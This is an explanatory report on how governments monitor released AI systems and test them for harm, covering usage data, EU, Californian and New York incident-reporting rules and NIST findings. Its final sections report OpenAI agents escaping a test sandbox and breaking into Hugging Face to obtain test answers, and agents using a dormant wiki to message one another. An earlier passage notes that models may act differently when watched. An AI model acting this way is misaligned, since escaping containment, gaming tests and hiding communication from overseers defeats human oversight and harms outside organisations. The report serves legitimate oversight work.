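# How regulators monitor AI systems after release and test them for harm

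## What regulators need to learn about AI systems, and which bodies do the work

Governments learn how artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave by monitoring those already in use and by testing systems for harm before or after release. Monitoring means collecting evidence on use, failures and effects. Researchers call it post-deployment monitoring, and the term in EU law is "post-market monitoring". Regulators, which are public authorities with legal powers over a product or firm, do some of this monitoring and testing. Testing institutes, which are state bodies that examine AI models but usually cannot force anyone to cooperate, do much of the rest.

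Most of the attention goes to general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which firms build into many products. Familiar examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Makers of medical devices and automated vehicles have faced similar oversight for longer. A developer is an organisation that builds a model or system, and a deployer is one that uses an AI system in its own service, as a hospital or a bank might.

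### Who holds the evidence

A developer usually knows far more about how its system behaves than any authority does. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, the text goes to OpenAI, which built the model, runs it and owns the application, and no authority routinely receives a copy. Whittlestone and Clark (2021) described the result in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*: companies released potentially harmful systems into mostly unregulated markets, and governments could not examine those systems closely enough to govern them. Stein and Dunlop (2024) wrote in *Safe beyond sale* that in most cases governments did not know whether their own courts or utility companies used AI.

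The developer does not have all the information about how its model is used either. Duolingo sells a language course that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, so Duolingo sees what its learners do, and OpenAI, which hosts the model, processes the same traffic under an expectation of confidentiality. The host and the developer can also be different companies, as when Microsoft hosts a model built by the French firm Mistral. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, point out that if many small users ran models this way, nobody could collect usage data at scale.

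Stein and colleagues divide the missing evidence into three kinds: which firms and sectors build on a model, how people use the resulting applications, and what harm follows. Harm is the hardest for a developer to see. A chat log shows the advice a sick person received and a hospital record shows whether that person arrived in time, but neither shows both. Stein and colleagues therefore want governments to link usage data to incident data, not merely collect more of each. Privacy limits how far governments can go, because people confide in chatbots, and Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of those conversations would restrict political freedom.

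### A model, a product and a use

A model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. A product adds an interface, standing instructions, tools such as web search, and safeguards (the refusals, filters and account checks that a developer adds to stop harmful use). The use is what particular people do with the product in a particular place. Test results for one of these do not reliably apply to the others, and the difference can be large, as it is for medical advice.

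*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, three large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots). Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action in each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers first gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models' answers included a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%.

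Then 1,298 members of the British public worked through the same scenarios as though they had fallen ill at home. Some could consult one of the three models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. People with a model identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition and chose the right action about as often.

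In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's opening message left out some of the relevant information. Across all conversations, the models still mentioned a relevant condition roughly two thirds to three quarters of the time, but they mixed it with wrong ones, and people often failed to pick it out. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

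None of the usual tests predicted this. A model could score above 80% on exam-style questions about the same conditions while the people using it scored below 20%. When a second model played the patient in place of the human participants, the results only weakly matched those of real people.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones do better on some set questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 study of written questions about breathing problems, found that ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product OpenAI launched in January 2026, understated 52% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes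 measured triage failure* (2026) replied that the test format causes part of such failures, and compared exam-style prompts with messages written the way a patient would write them. But ChatGPT Health was not available in the researchers' region, so they tested general models instead, and their main objection is to the test method and does not show that the product is safe. None of these three studies had real patients using the models. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the stage such tests skip, when a worried person has not yet turned symptoms into a tidy case.

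Developers could also find such problems before launch by running the same controlled experiment as Bean and colleagues, who recommend doing so. The case for monitoring after release rests on changes that no earlier experiment can cover. Developers keep updating their systems, so a system that conformed to a rule at launch may not conform a year later, as Whittlestone and Clark observed. Customers connect models to tools that the developer never tried, and people find uses that nobody planned for. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly calls monitoring crucial because AI systems vary unpredictably.

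### Adversarial testing and levels of access

Ordinary testing measures how a system performs on typical tasks. In adversarial testing, or red teaming, testers try to make the system fail or cause harm, for instance by disguising a request for help with a cyberattack to get it past the safeguards. How much either kind of test can find depends heavily on how much access the developer gives the testers.

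| What the tester gets | What it makes possible | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Checking what any customer could see or extract | Safeguards may hide what the model can do, and usage caps limit the number of trials |
| A programming interface, ideally before release | Large numbers of automated queries, early enough to affect the launch | The inner workings, and often the reason for a refusal or failure |
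| A version without safeguards | An estimate of the most the model can do | What the public could obtain once the safeguards are on |
| Internal documents | Checking the developer's claims, and aiming tests at likely weak points | Direct evidence of behaviour |
| The model's weights and internal signals | Stronger attacks, retraining to bring out dormant abilities, study of internal mechanisms | How people will use the finished product |

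Researchers describe a tester's access to an AI system in terms borrowed from software security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access is full access to the system, including the model's weights, and "outside-the-box" access covers documents, data and the developer's own test results. Access to a version without safeguards still counts as black-box, since the tester sees only its outputs.

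The difference between the second and third columns matters when a government announces a result. In late 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an OpenAI model had solved, in a little over five hours, a cyberattack test that its staff had expected to use for months. According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı*, the tested version lacked the public version's safeguards against cyberattacks. The result is good evidence about the model but, as OpenAI replied, much weaker evidence of what an ordinary subscriber could do with the product.

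*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, meaning the ability to query the system, because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues agree that querying is useful but argue that it is not enough. Testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so they miss rare failures. They also cannot separate the model's behavior from the effects of its filters, and a developer who knows the test questions could adjust the system's answers to those questions alone. The two positions are compatible, because black-box access can be the minimum for an audit even if serious risks warrant more.

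Developers' main objection to giving outside testers more access is security. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) partly agree, since next-word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design and a malicious tester could misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. They think developers can contain most of the risk, for example by letting testers run deep analyses through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. That seems right for leaks of the weights, but it does less to stop testers from taking what they learn at one company to the next.

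Testers' access also depends on how much time they have. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their legal duties for general-purpose models. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time, testers can run existing tests and catch obvious problems, but they usually can't build new tests or repeat those that went wrong.

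### From a proposal to a set of institutions

The idea that governments should do this work continuously owes much to Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Clark, then at the AI developer Anthropic. They distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about a question, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time. Their example was face recognition. In 2018 an academic project, Gender Shades, found that commercial systems performed unevenly across gender and skin type, and IBM responded by updating its own. In 2019 NIST examined more than a hundred systems and also found marked differences between groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted a constant stream of such results instead of periodic audits like these two. They also wanted governments to own the core of the work, because otherwise industry would pay for measurements that suited its own interests.

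Their proposal limited governments to testing commercially available systems, with no more access than an ordinary customer has. The institutes that governments founded from 2023 onward dropped this limit and asked developers for models before release.

The UK founded the first AI safety institute in November 2023. Now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), it is a research organisation inside a government department, with more than 100 technical staff and "priority access to top models". It can request this access but cannot compel it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and count similar bodies in ten other countries, but describe its access as dependent on developers' goodwill and under threat. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's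 *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access as a gap. Under the committee's plan, as summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, AISI would continue to supply technical evidence, and a separate new regulator would have the power to demand verification or stop a release.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In 2026, after an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models by agreement with developers, and its other work is advisory. For example, the ten practices it helped write for handling incidents with AI agents are voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST,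 NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Its independence is in some doubt. An Associated Press story of November 2026, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described a tiny division without a permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' version, *AP sources* (2026), reports that officials were asked to report informally to a White House office.

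The AI Office is the unit of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It can evaluate a model itself, require the developer to provide information and take corrective measures, and impose sanctions, according to the Commission's *European AI Office*. Each EU country also has market surveillance authorities, which police the safety of products on sale. They deal mainly with finished AI systems, and the Act lets them demand documents and order a firm to correct or withdraw a system.

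Sector regulators had such powers long before general-purpose AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) monitors the effects of drugs across the population, links them to what individual doctors observe, and can change a warning label or, in extreme cases, take a product off the market. Stein and colleagues propose this as a model for AI because the monitoring directly informs decisions. But this authority covers only products that count as medical, so a general chatbot that people ask about chest pain may fall outside it, even though the AI Office can examine the underlying model.

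## Tracking how released AI systems are used

An authority has to know roughly how many people ask a chatbot for medical advice before it can judge whether that advice is a public danger, and it usually depends on the developer for this number. Stein and colleagues listed figures that a government could request for each of their three kinds of evidence. They modelled many of these on figures that authorities already collect about payments, medicines and online platforms.

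### What a government could ask for

| Layer | Examples of data | Who usually holds them | How a government could get them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration and use of the model | Number of users; volume of requests by industry and region; downtime | The company that hosts the model | Voluntary data feeds; compulsory business surveys |
| Use of the application | Purpose of requests, such as CV screening or therapy; how often the system uses tools such as a web browser; anonymised chat logs | The company that runs the application | Totals supplied by the company; logs donated by users; access for researchers |
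| Incidents and impacts | Refused requests; closed accounts; failures and injuries | Developers for misuse; hospitals, employers and affected people for harm | Compulsory reports; an ombudsman; press reports and public databases; surveys |

The data in the first row contain no information about individuals, but a breakdown by industry could show how heavily a sector relies on one model. If most recruiters in a sector screen CVs with the same model, a bias in that model affects applicants at all of those firms, and a candidate wrongly rejected by one employer will probably be rejected by the next. Stein and colleagues suggest sorting requests by Standard Industrial Classification code, which statisticians already use to group businesses. They also suggest tracking how often model hosts go offline, as the UK's Financial Conduct Authority does for payment firms, because an outage does more damage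 as more services rely on the same model.

Britain already has two ways of collecting figures like these. Payment companies supply the Office for National Statistics (ONS) with aggregated data, and the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the ONS compel businesses to answer surveys. Voluntary reporting is easier to start, but firms on good terms with the government will probably share the most, which biases the data. Compulsory surveys avoid this bias, but officials have to know enough about the industry to ask for the right figures. Stein and colleagues expect governments to learn this by requesting one figure, analysing it, and using the result to decide what to request next.

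The second layer shows a government which regulator should pay attention. A surge in therapy-like conversations is a matter for health authorities, and a surge in CV screening is one for equality bodies. Chat logs are the most informative source, and researchers have built a public collection, WildChat, of about a million ChatGPT conversations whose participants agreed to share them. But people who know that someone will read their conversations are an unusual sample, because those who confide most in a chatbot are probably the least willing to share what they wrote.

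Misuse figures in the third layer are hard to interpret. A rise in closed accounts may mean that more people are attempting fraud or that the developer has become better at catching them. Stein and colleagues warn that publishing the figure could also give developers a reason to look less hard for misuse, because the company that detects the most would appear to have the most.

### Why incident counts need usage counts

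Regulators need to combine incident reports with usage data to compare the risks of AI systems. Suppose two companies sell chatbots that advise people on their medicines, and over a year an authority receives 12 reports of harm involving the first and 3 involving the second. If people used the first chatbot 4 million times and the second 200,000 times, the first had 3 reports per million uses and the second had 15. The second therefore had five times as many reports per use, although it had only a quarter as many in total.

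Three incidents are few enough that chance could have played a part. If both chatbots were equally dangerous, the second, with just under 5% of all uses, would account for three or more of the 15 incidents about 3% of the time. That justifies an inquiry but is weak grounds for taking the product off the market.

The number of uses also depends on what a company counts as a use. Suppose the first company counted 4 million messages, while the second counted whole conversations. If an average conversation has eight messages, the first chatbot had 500,000 conversations and its rate is 24 per million conversations, higher than the second chatbot's.

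Incomplete reporting can reverse the ranking as well. Suppose both companies count uses the same way, but the second chatbot's users are nurses whose hospital requires them to report every failure, while only one in ten people harmed by the first chatbot reports it. The first chatbot would then have caused 120 incidents, or 30 per million uses. To compare products, an authority therefore needs common definitions of a use and an incident, and some estimate of how many incidents go unreported.

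### The EU's monitoring duty

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act already requires some companies to collect data on how their systems perform in use. It applies to "high-risk" systems, mainly those that serve a safety function in regulated products such as lifts, and those used for listed sensitive purposes such as hiring or credit scoring. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the text as amended in 2026.

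When a software firm develops a CV-ranking tool and sells it to employers, the Act calls the firm the provider and each employer a deployer. The firm must first set up a monitoring system in proportion to the tool's risks and write a monitoring plan, which becomes part of the technical documentation. For as long as the tool is in use, the firm must then collect and analyse performance data, from employers or other sources, and check that the tool still meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. Where relevant, the analysis covers how the tool interacts with other AI systems. The firm uses this monitoring to find out when it must make corrections.

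Much of the data for this monitoring comes from logs. Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, partly for this purpose. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a rejected applicant complains after a month, the relevant logs should therefore still exist, but some logs may be deleted before a pattern that takes two years to emerge can be detected.

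Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, so the software firm will largely depend on its contracts with employers for information. The article also does not require providers to send regular figures to an authority. Stein and colleagues go further than its wording when they describe it as mandating "metric reporting". An authority can inspect the documentation, and providers must separately report serious incidents within days, but nobody in government automatically receives the number of CVs that the tool ranked. The duty also excludes sensitive operational data held by police forces that use AI systems, so providers may know least about some of the uses with the gravest consequences for individuals.

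The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, changed both the timetable and the paperwork. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, such as the CV tool, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). In the preamble to the EU's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators explain that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late, which made compliance more burdensome than they had expected.

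The delay may not cover monitoring in every case. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists Article 72 as applying since 2 August 2026 to high-risk AI in one group of regulated products. That is hard to reconcile with the postponement, because under Article 72 providers must check their systems against requirements that do not yet apply to them.

The original Act also required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by 2 February 2026. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. A Council of the EU document on the proposal presented the removal of a harmonised plan as added flexibility, and the law firm Steptoe notes that providers must still have a monitoring system and a plan. A binding template would have required every maker of CV tools to record the same elements, so an authority could have compared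 their plans. Under the guidance, each firm may choose its own measures, and the suggested ones are due only three months before the first duties begin.

### The Code of Practice

Article 72 does not cover general-purpose models as such. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out voluntary monitoring measures for the most capable models, which EU law classes as posing systemic risk.

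Signatories to the Code agree to gather information after a model's release about what it can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. They use this information to judge whether the risk is still acceptable and whether to update the model report they submit to the AI Office. A company that builds its own product on its model must also monitor the model there. The Code lists methods signatories can use, including collecting user feedback, opening anonymous reporting channels, paying people who find flaws, watching public forums and software repositories for patterns of use, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy.

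Signatories also agree to give independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The model framework that METR (2025), an American organisation that tests AI models, wrote for developers also separates monitoring methods from independent external assessment. The outside evaluation is stronger than the monitoring because evaluators can find problems that the developer missed or preferred to overlook. A signatory must take the listed monitoring methods into account but can choose among them, and none of them requires it to publish how often people use the model or for what. The AI Office could therefore be unable to work out an incident rate even after reading every signatory's report.

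### How developers summarise conversations

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI handle far more conversations than their staff could read, and they have promised users a degree of privacy, so they use AI models to analyze the conversations. In Anthropic's tool, Clio, a model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups descriptions with similar meanings, a model gives each group a title and a summary, and the tool discards groups that come from too few people. Staff see a map of topics with the size of each. From such analyses, the companies mostly publish percentages, such as the share of traffic that concerns programming, writing or schoolwork.

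These summaries answer some of the second-layer questions with little effort. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, describes their limits, drawing partly on the Clio team's own cautions. The tool cannot establish what a person intended by a request, and patterns among Claude's users may not hold for other chatbots with different users. Chat data also do not directly show the effects on society. The most important limit for safety is a trade-off the Clio team describes between privacy and detail. Discarding small groups protects individuals, but it could also remove the first signs of a rare and serious problem, such as a handful of people asking about the same poison.

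Regulators cannot check from the published shares how the company drew its sample, which customers it left out or how often the model misclassified conversations. Even small error rates can badly distort the results. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million conversations involve suicidal thoughts, and that the model finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 10,990 conversations, and the company would report about eleven times the true share. If the model instead missed half of the real cases and flagged no others, the company would report half the true share.

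Regulators could test how accurately a company's tool identifies the topics of conversations without seeing any real ones. They could write several thousand conversations with known topics, have the company run them through the tool, and compare the topics it reports with the correct ones. Anthropic's researchers tested their tool, Clio, on invented conversations. A regulator's test would be more convincing because the company would not have written the conversations, but it could not show whether the company ran the tool on the right real conversations.

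### Surveys and official statistics

Some data on AI use comes from sources other than the developer. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, and the share that said yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) and *AI and Employment* (economist Alex Tabarrok, August 2026). Outside researchers also use web-traffic estimates from firms such as SimilarWeb to gauge how popular a chatbot is.

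Surveys can reveal behaviour that no single company's logs capture. Some employees have approved AI tools at work but ask a chatbot certain questions from a personal account, which participants in the NIST workshops described as an obstacle to monitoring. The employer's records will not include those questions, and the chatbot's developer may not know that they concern work. Some employees will be reluctant to admit the practice in a survey.

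Surveys of firms are a poor substitute for usage counts, however. A bakery that once asked a chatbot to write an advertisement and a bank that runs every loan application through a model each count as one firm using AI. People may also not realise that a product contains AI. Surveys of the general population are probably most useful for estimating unreported incidents, the third problem in the medicines example. If a survey found that only one in ten people harmed by a chatbot's advice had told anyone, an authority could roughly adjust its incident counts.

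### What NIST found about gaps in method

Monitoring teams disagree about how to do the work even when they have full access to the data. In April and May 2025, NIST's CAISI held three workshops with a total of more than 250 participants from federal agencies, companies and universities. Rao and colleagues sorted participants' comments and extracts from 87 papers into six kinds of monitoring: whether a system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, whether it resists attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society. They deliberately left out the spread of AI through the economy, which the surveys above cover.

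Participants' most general complaint was the lack of an accepted standard for what to measure. Metrics vary with the use, which makes common tools hard to build, and each existing database of AI incidents applies its own criteria. The same problem arises with the two chatbot companies that count uses differently, and it would limit even a regulator that could demand any figure.

Checking whether a released system still works is hard because real questions, unlike those in a benchmark, rarely come with correct answers. The right answer to a user's medical question may emerge weeks later, take a doctor's time to establish or never be known. Teams therefore struggle to notice "drift", a gradual fall in performance as the questions or the world change. Several participants also asked what the baseline was and how far a system should stray from it before anyone steps in.

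Developers also know little about who uses their systems. Participants wanted to know whether users were children, doctors or people caring for the elderly, because the risks differ between these groups, but it is hard to find out without collecting identifying information. User feedback is biased because most people ignore pop-up surveys and those who answer tend to be unhappy. When a system's parts run on many separate computers, its logs are scattered too, which makes it hard to reconstruct what happened.

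Two of the problems may get worse as models become more capable. A model might behave differently when it detects monitoring, so logs that show no problems would be weak evidence that there are none. Models with published weights are, as one participant said, "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

The report is a careful record of what practitioners found difficult in early 2025. Rao and colleagues did not test any monitoring method, so they cannot say how often monitoring misses a serious problem or which gaps would be cheapest to close. Human interaction took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the research papers, while security took up a smaller share. This suggests that researchers are neglecting human interaction even though practitioners care about it, but the difference may partly reflect who attended.

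### Privacy, trade secrets and state surveillance

Privacy is a stronger objection to collecting chat logs than to collecting most other monitoring data, such as requests per industry or hours of downtime, which contain nothing about individuals. Logs contain confessions, diagnoses and other people's secrets, and deleting names does not always hide the person. Similarly, a system of identifiers for AI agents could expose a user even if the identifier itself revealed nothing, because the times and details of an agent's actions might be enough to work out who was behind it. Stein and colleagues propose consent, anonymisation and limiting access to as few staff as possible. Those rules are sensible when logs are necessary, and they are also a reason to collect aggregate counts first.

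Developers have some reason to object on trade secret grounds, because competitors could use a table of AI use by industry to see which markets nobody has yet served. Stein and colleagues reply that limited publication might promote competition that creates wealth, and they warn that commercial interests can conflict with public safety where governments promise complete confidentiality for safety data. A workable compromise would be to give regulators the detailed figures and publish coarser ones later, as statistical offices often do with company data, though this would not satisfy a developer who distrusts the regulator's security.

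The hardest objection to this tracking is that it could enable state surveillance, which anonymising the data only partly prevents. A hostile government could use a monthly count of questions about abortion or protest in each region to decide where to send the police, even though the count contains no names. Legal limits on how officials use the data help only as long as the government respects them. It is safer to leave sensitive categories out of routine reporting, even though some of them, such as self-harm, are the ones a health authority would most like to follow.

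The remaining option is to let the developer analyse the logs and send the government only the results. This protects users' privacy best, but the authority has to trust the company's analysis. An independent auditor working inside the company could check it by re-examining a sample of conversations and reporting the error rate. The logs would stay with the company, though one more person might read what users wrote. The amended AI Act lets the AI Office appoint outside experts and auditors for the systems it supervises, which include those built by the same company as the underlying model.

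## Reporting incidents to the authorities

Usage figures show how much people rely on an AI system, but authorities also need to know when it fails. Laws that require developers to report failures are recent. In July 2025, only China and the EU had such laws for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, broke into two outside organisations. These break-ins can be used to check what the laws would have required.

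### A report under the EU's AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as a tool that ranks CVs. An employer in Spain that notices the tool rejecting nearly every applicant over 50 may have found a "serious incident", because age discrimination in hiring breaches EU law and the term includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The definition, which Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces, also includes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment.

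The employer contacts the company that made the tool, which has to judge whether the tool caused the rejections. If the company does not answer within 24 hours, its duties pass to the employer, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the company must report as soon as it finds a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The first report can be incomplete. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", meaning a breach that harms people's collective interests across several countries. If the tool was rejecting older applicants all over Europe, the company might therefore have only two days.

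The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened, in this case Spain. That authority informs the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, takes appropriate measures within seven days, and notifies the Commission whether or not it has acted. Meanwhile, the firm investigates its own tool, assesses the risk and corrects the fault. It must tell the authority before making any change that could obscure the cause.

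Deciding whether an event qualifies is probably the hardest step. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies assessing this threshold uniformly as a key difficulty. For example, one employer sees only its own applicants, and a bias against older people becomes visible only over many decisions, so the firm and the authority could reasonably disagree about the day on which anyone "became aware" of it. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance by 2 August 2025 and published a draft eight weeks late (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Lawyers at Latham & Watkins read the draft's examples as a sign that the Commission wants broad reporting (*European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*). They also note that sectors with equivalent duties, such as critical infrastructure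 under EU cybersecurity law, would use Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the article takes effect. But the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so probably few firms, if any, will have to file incident reports under it before December 2027.

### Four rules compared

The Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), does not cover general-purpose models, which have their own rule. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets deadlines in days for these reports, in the chapter that the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces.

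California's SB 53 (reporting section published by Counsel Stack) applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. California, New York and Illinois all use the term "critical safety incident" and define it identically.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What they must report | Time limit |
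|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73, EU AI Act | Provider of a high-risk system, to the market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
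| Code of Practice, EU | Signatory with a systemic-risk model, to the AI Office and any relevant national authority | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights | From awareness that its model was involved: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| SB 53, California | Frontier developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury after tampering with or theft of weights, or after loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer by its model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
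| RAISE Act, New York | Frontier developer, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The same events as in California | 72 hours from a finding or a reasonable belief that an incident occurred; 24 hours for imminent danger |

The definitions matter more than the time limits. According to Counsel Stack, California defines catastrophic risk as a material contribution, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of damage. If a thief copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, a signatory to the Code would have five days to tell the AI Office, but under this definition the developer would not have to report the theft to California.

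The required contents of a report differ just as much. California asks for the date, why the event qualifies as an incident, "a short and plain statement" and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report later. A signatory to the Code must describe the harm, the victims, the chain of events and its response, then update the AI Office at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, it must deliver a final report that analyses the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. The AI Office could learn from this report how to prevent similar incidents, but Californian officials could rarely learn that from a short statement.

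### Near misses and internal tests

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". None of the four rules requires a report on a near miss as such. Under the Code, reports include data on near misses only as background to a serious incident that did happen. The California and New York rules come closest because their deception category requires no injury, but the deception must also show a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

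A model can also do something nobody intended without causing obvious damage. In 2026 researchers found that OpenAI's agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, written about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, and the Commission later confirmed that the company had filed an incident report but would not say when it was filed, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Nobody had stolen anything, and no time limit in the Code clearly applied. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI had treated the case as a research finding, not a security incident.

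Internal testing is the other gap. The AI Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market, and the duty in Article 55 depends on market access, as Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. The Code is arguably broader, since signatories promise to track and report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which its preamble extends to development before release. A developer could argue that a voluntary code cannot extend the legal duties it helps firms meet. California's and New York's laws clearly cover models used only internally. New York will also require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months.

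Some American legislators want to require reports of certain incidents even if they cause no harm. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the federal FRONTIER bill has four triggers for a report, three of which do not require injury or damage: unauthorised access to weights, deception of the developer and loss of control. The US House of Representatives' draft *AI Incident Reporting Act* (June 2026) would cover models that try to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access to systems. It would exclude behaviour that a test was designed to provoke, if the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not suggest that something similar would happen in deployment.

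### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work and placed the agents in a computing environment without internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to obtain the test's answers.

- **11 July:** The agents attack Hugging Face's systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.
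- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous AI agent system has broken in. It does not know whose. OpenAI gets in touch to ask about the attack.
- **19 July:** OpenAI links break-ins on its own internal systems to its cyberattack tests and starts to cancel the exposed credentials.
- **20 July:** OpenAI asks Hugging Face to help cancel some credentials and realises that its agents carried out the attack, as Willison explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.
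- **21 July:** OpenAI makes its role public, in a statement that OpenAI (2026) updated eight days later with the names of its outside investigators.
- **26 August:** OpenAI's technical report says that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Article 73 did not apply, because the agents were not a high-risk system on the EU market. The Code's five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach fits the event. OpenAI has signed the Code and knew of its models' involvement on 20 July, so a report to the AI Office would have been due by 25 July, with an update at most four weeks later. The objection about internal testing applies here, since OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was a research model it had never released. The objection is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol,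 which also took part, if OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU. OpenAI made a public statement well within five days, but a post on a company's website is not a report to the AI Office and need not contain the information specified in the Code.

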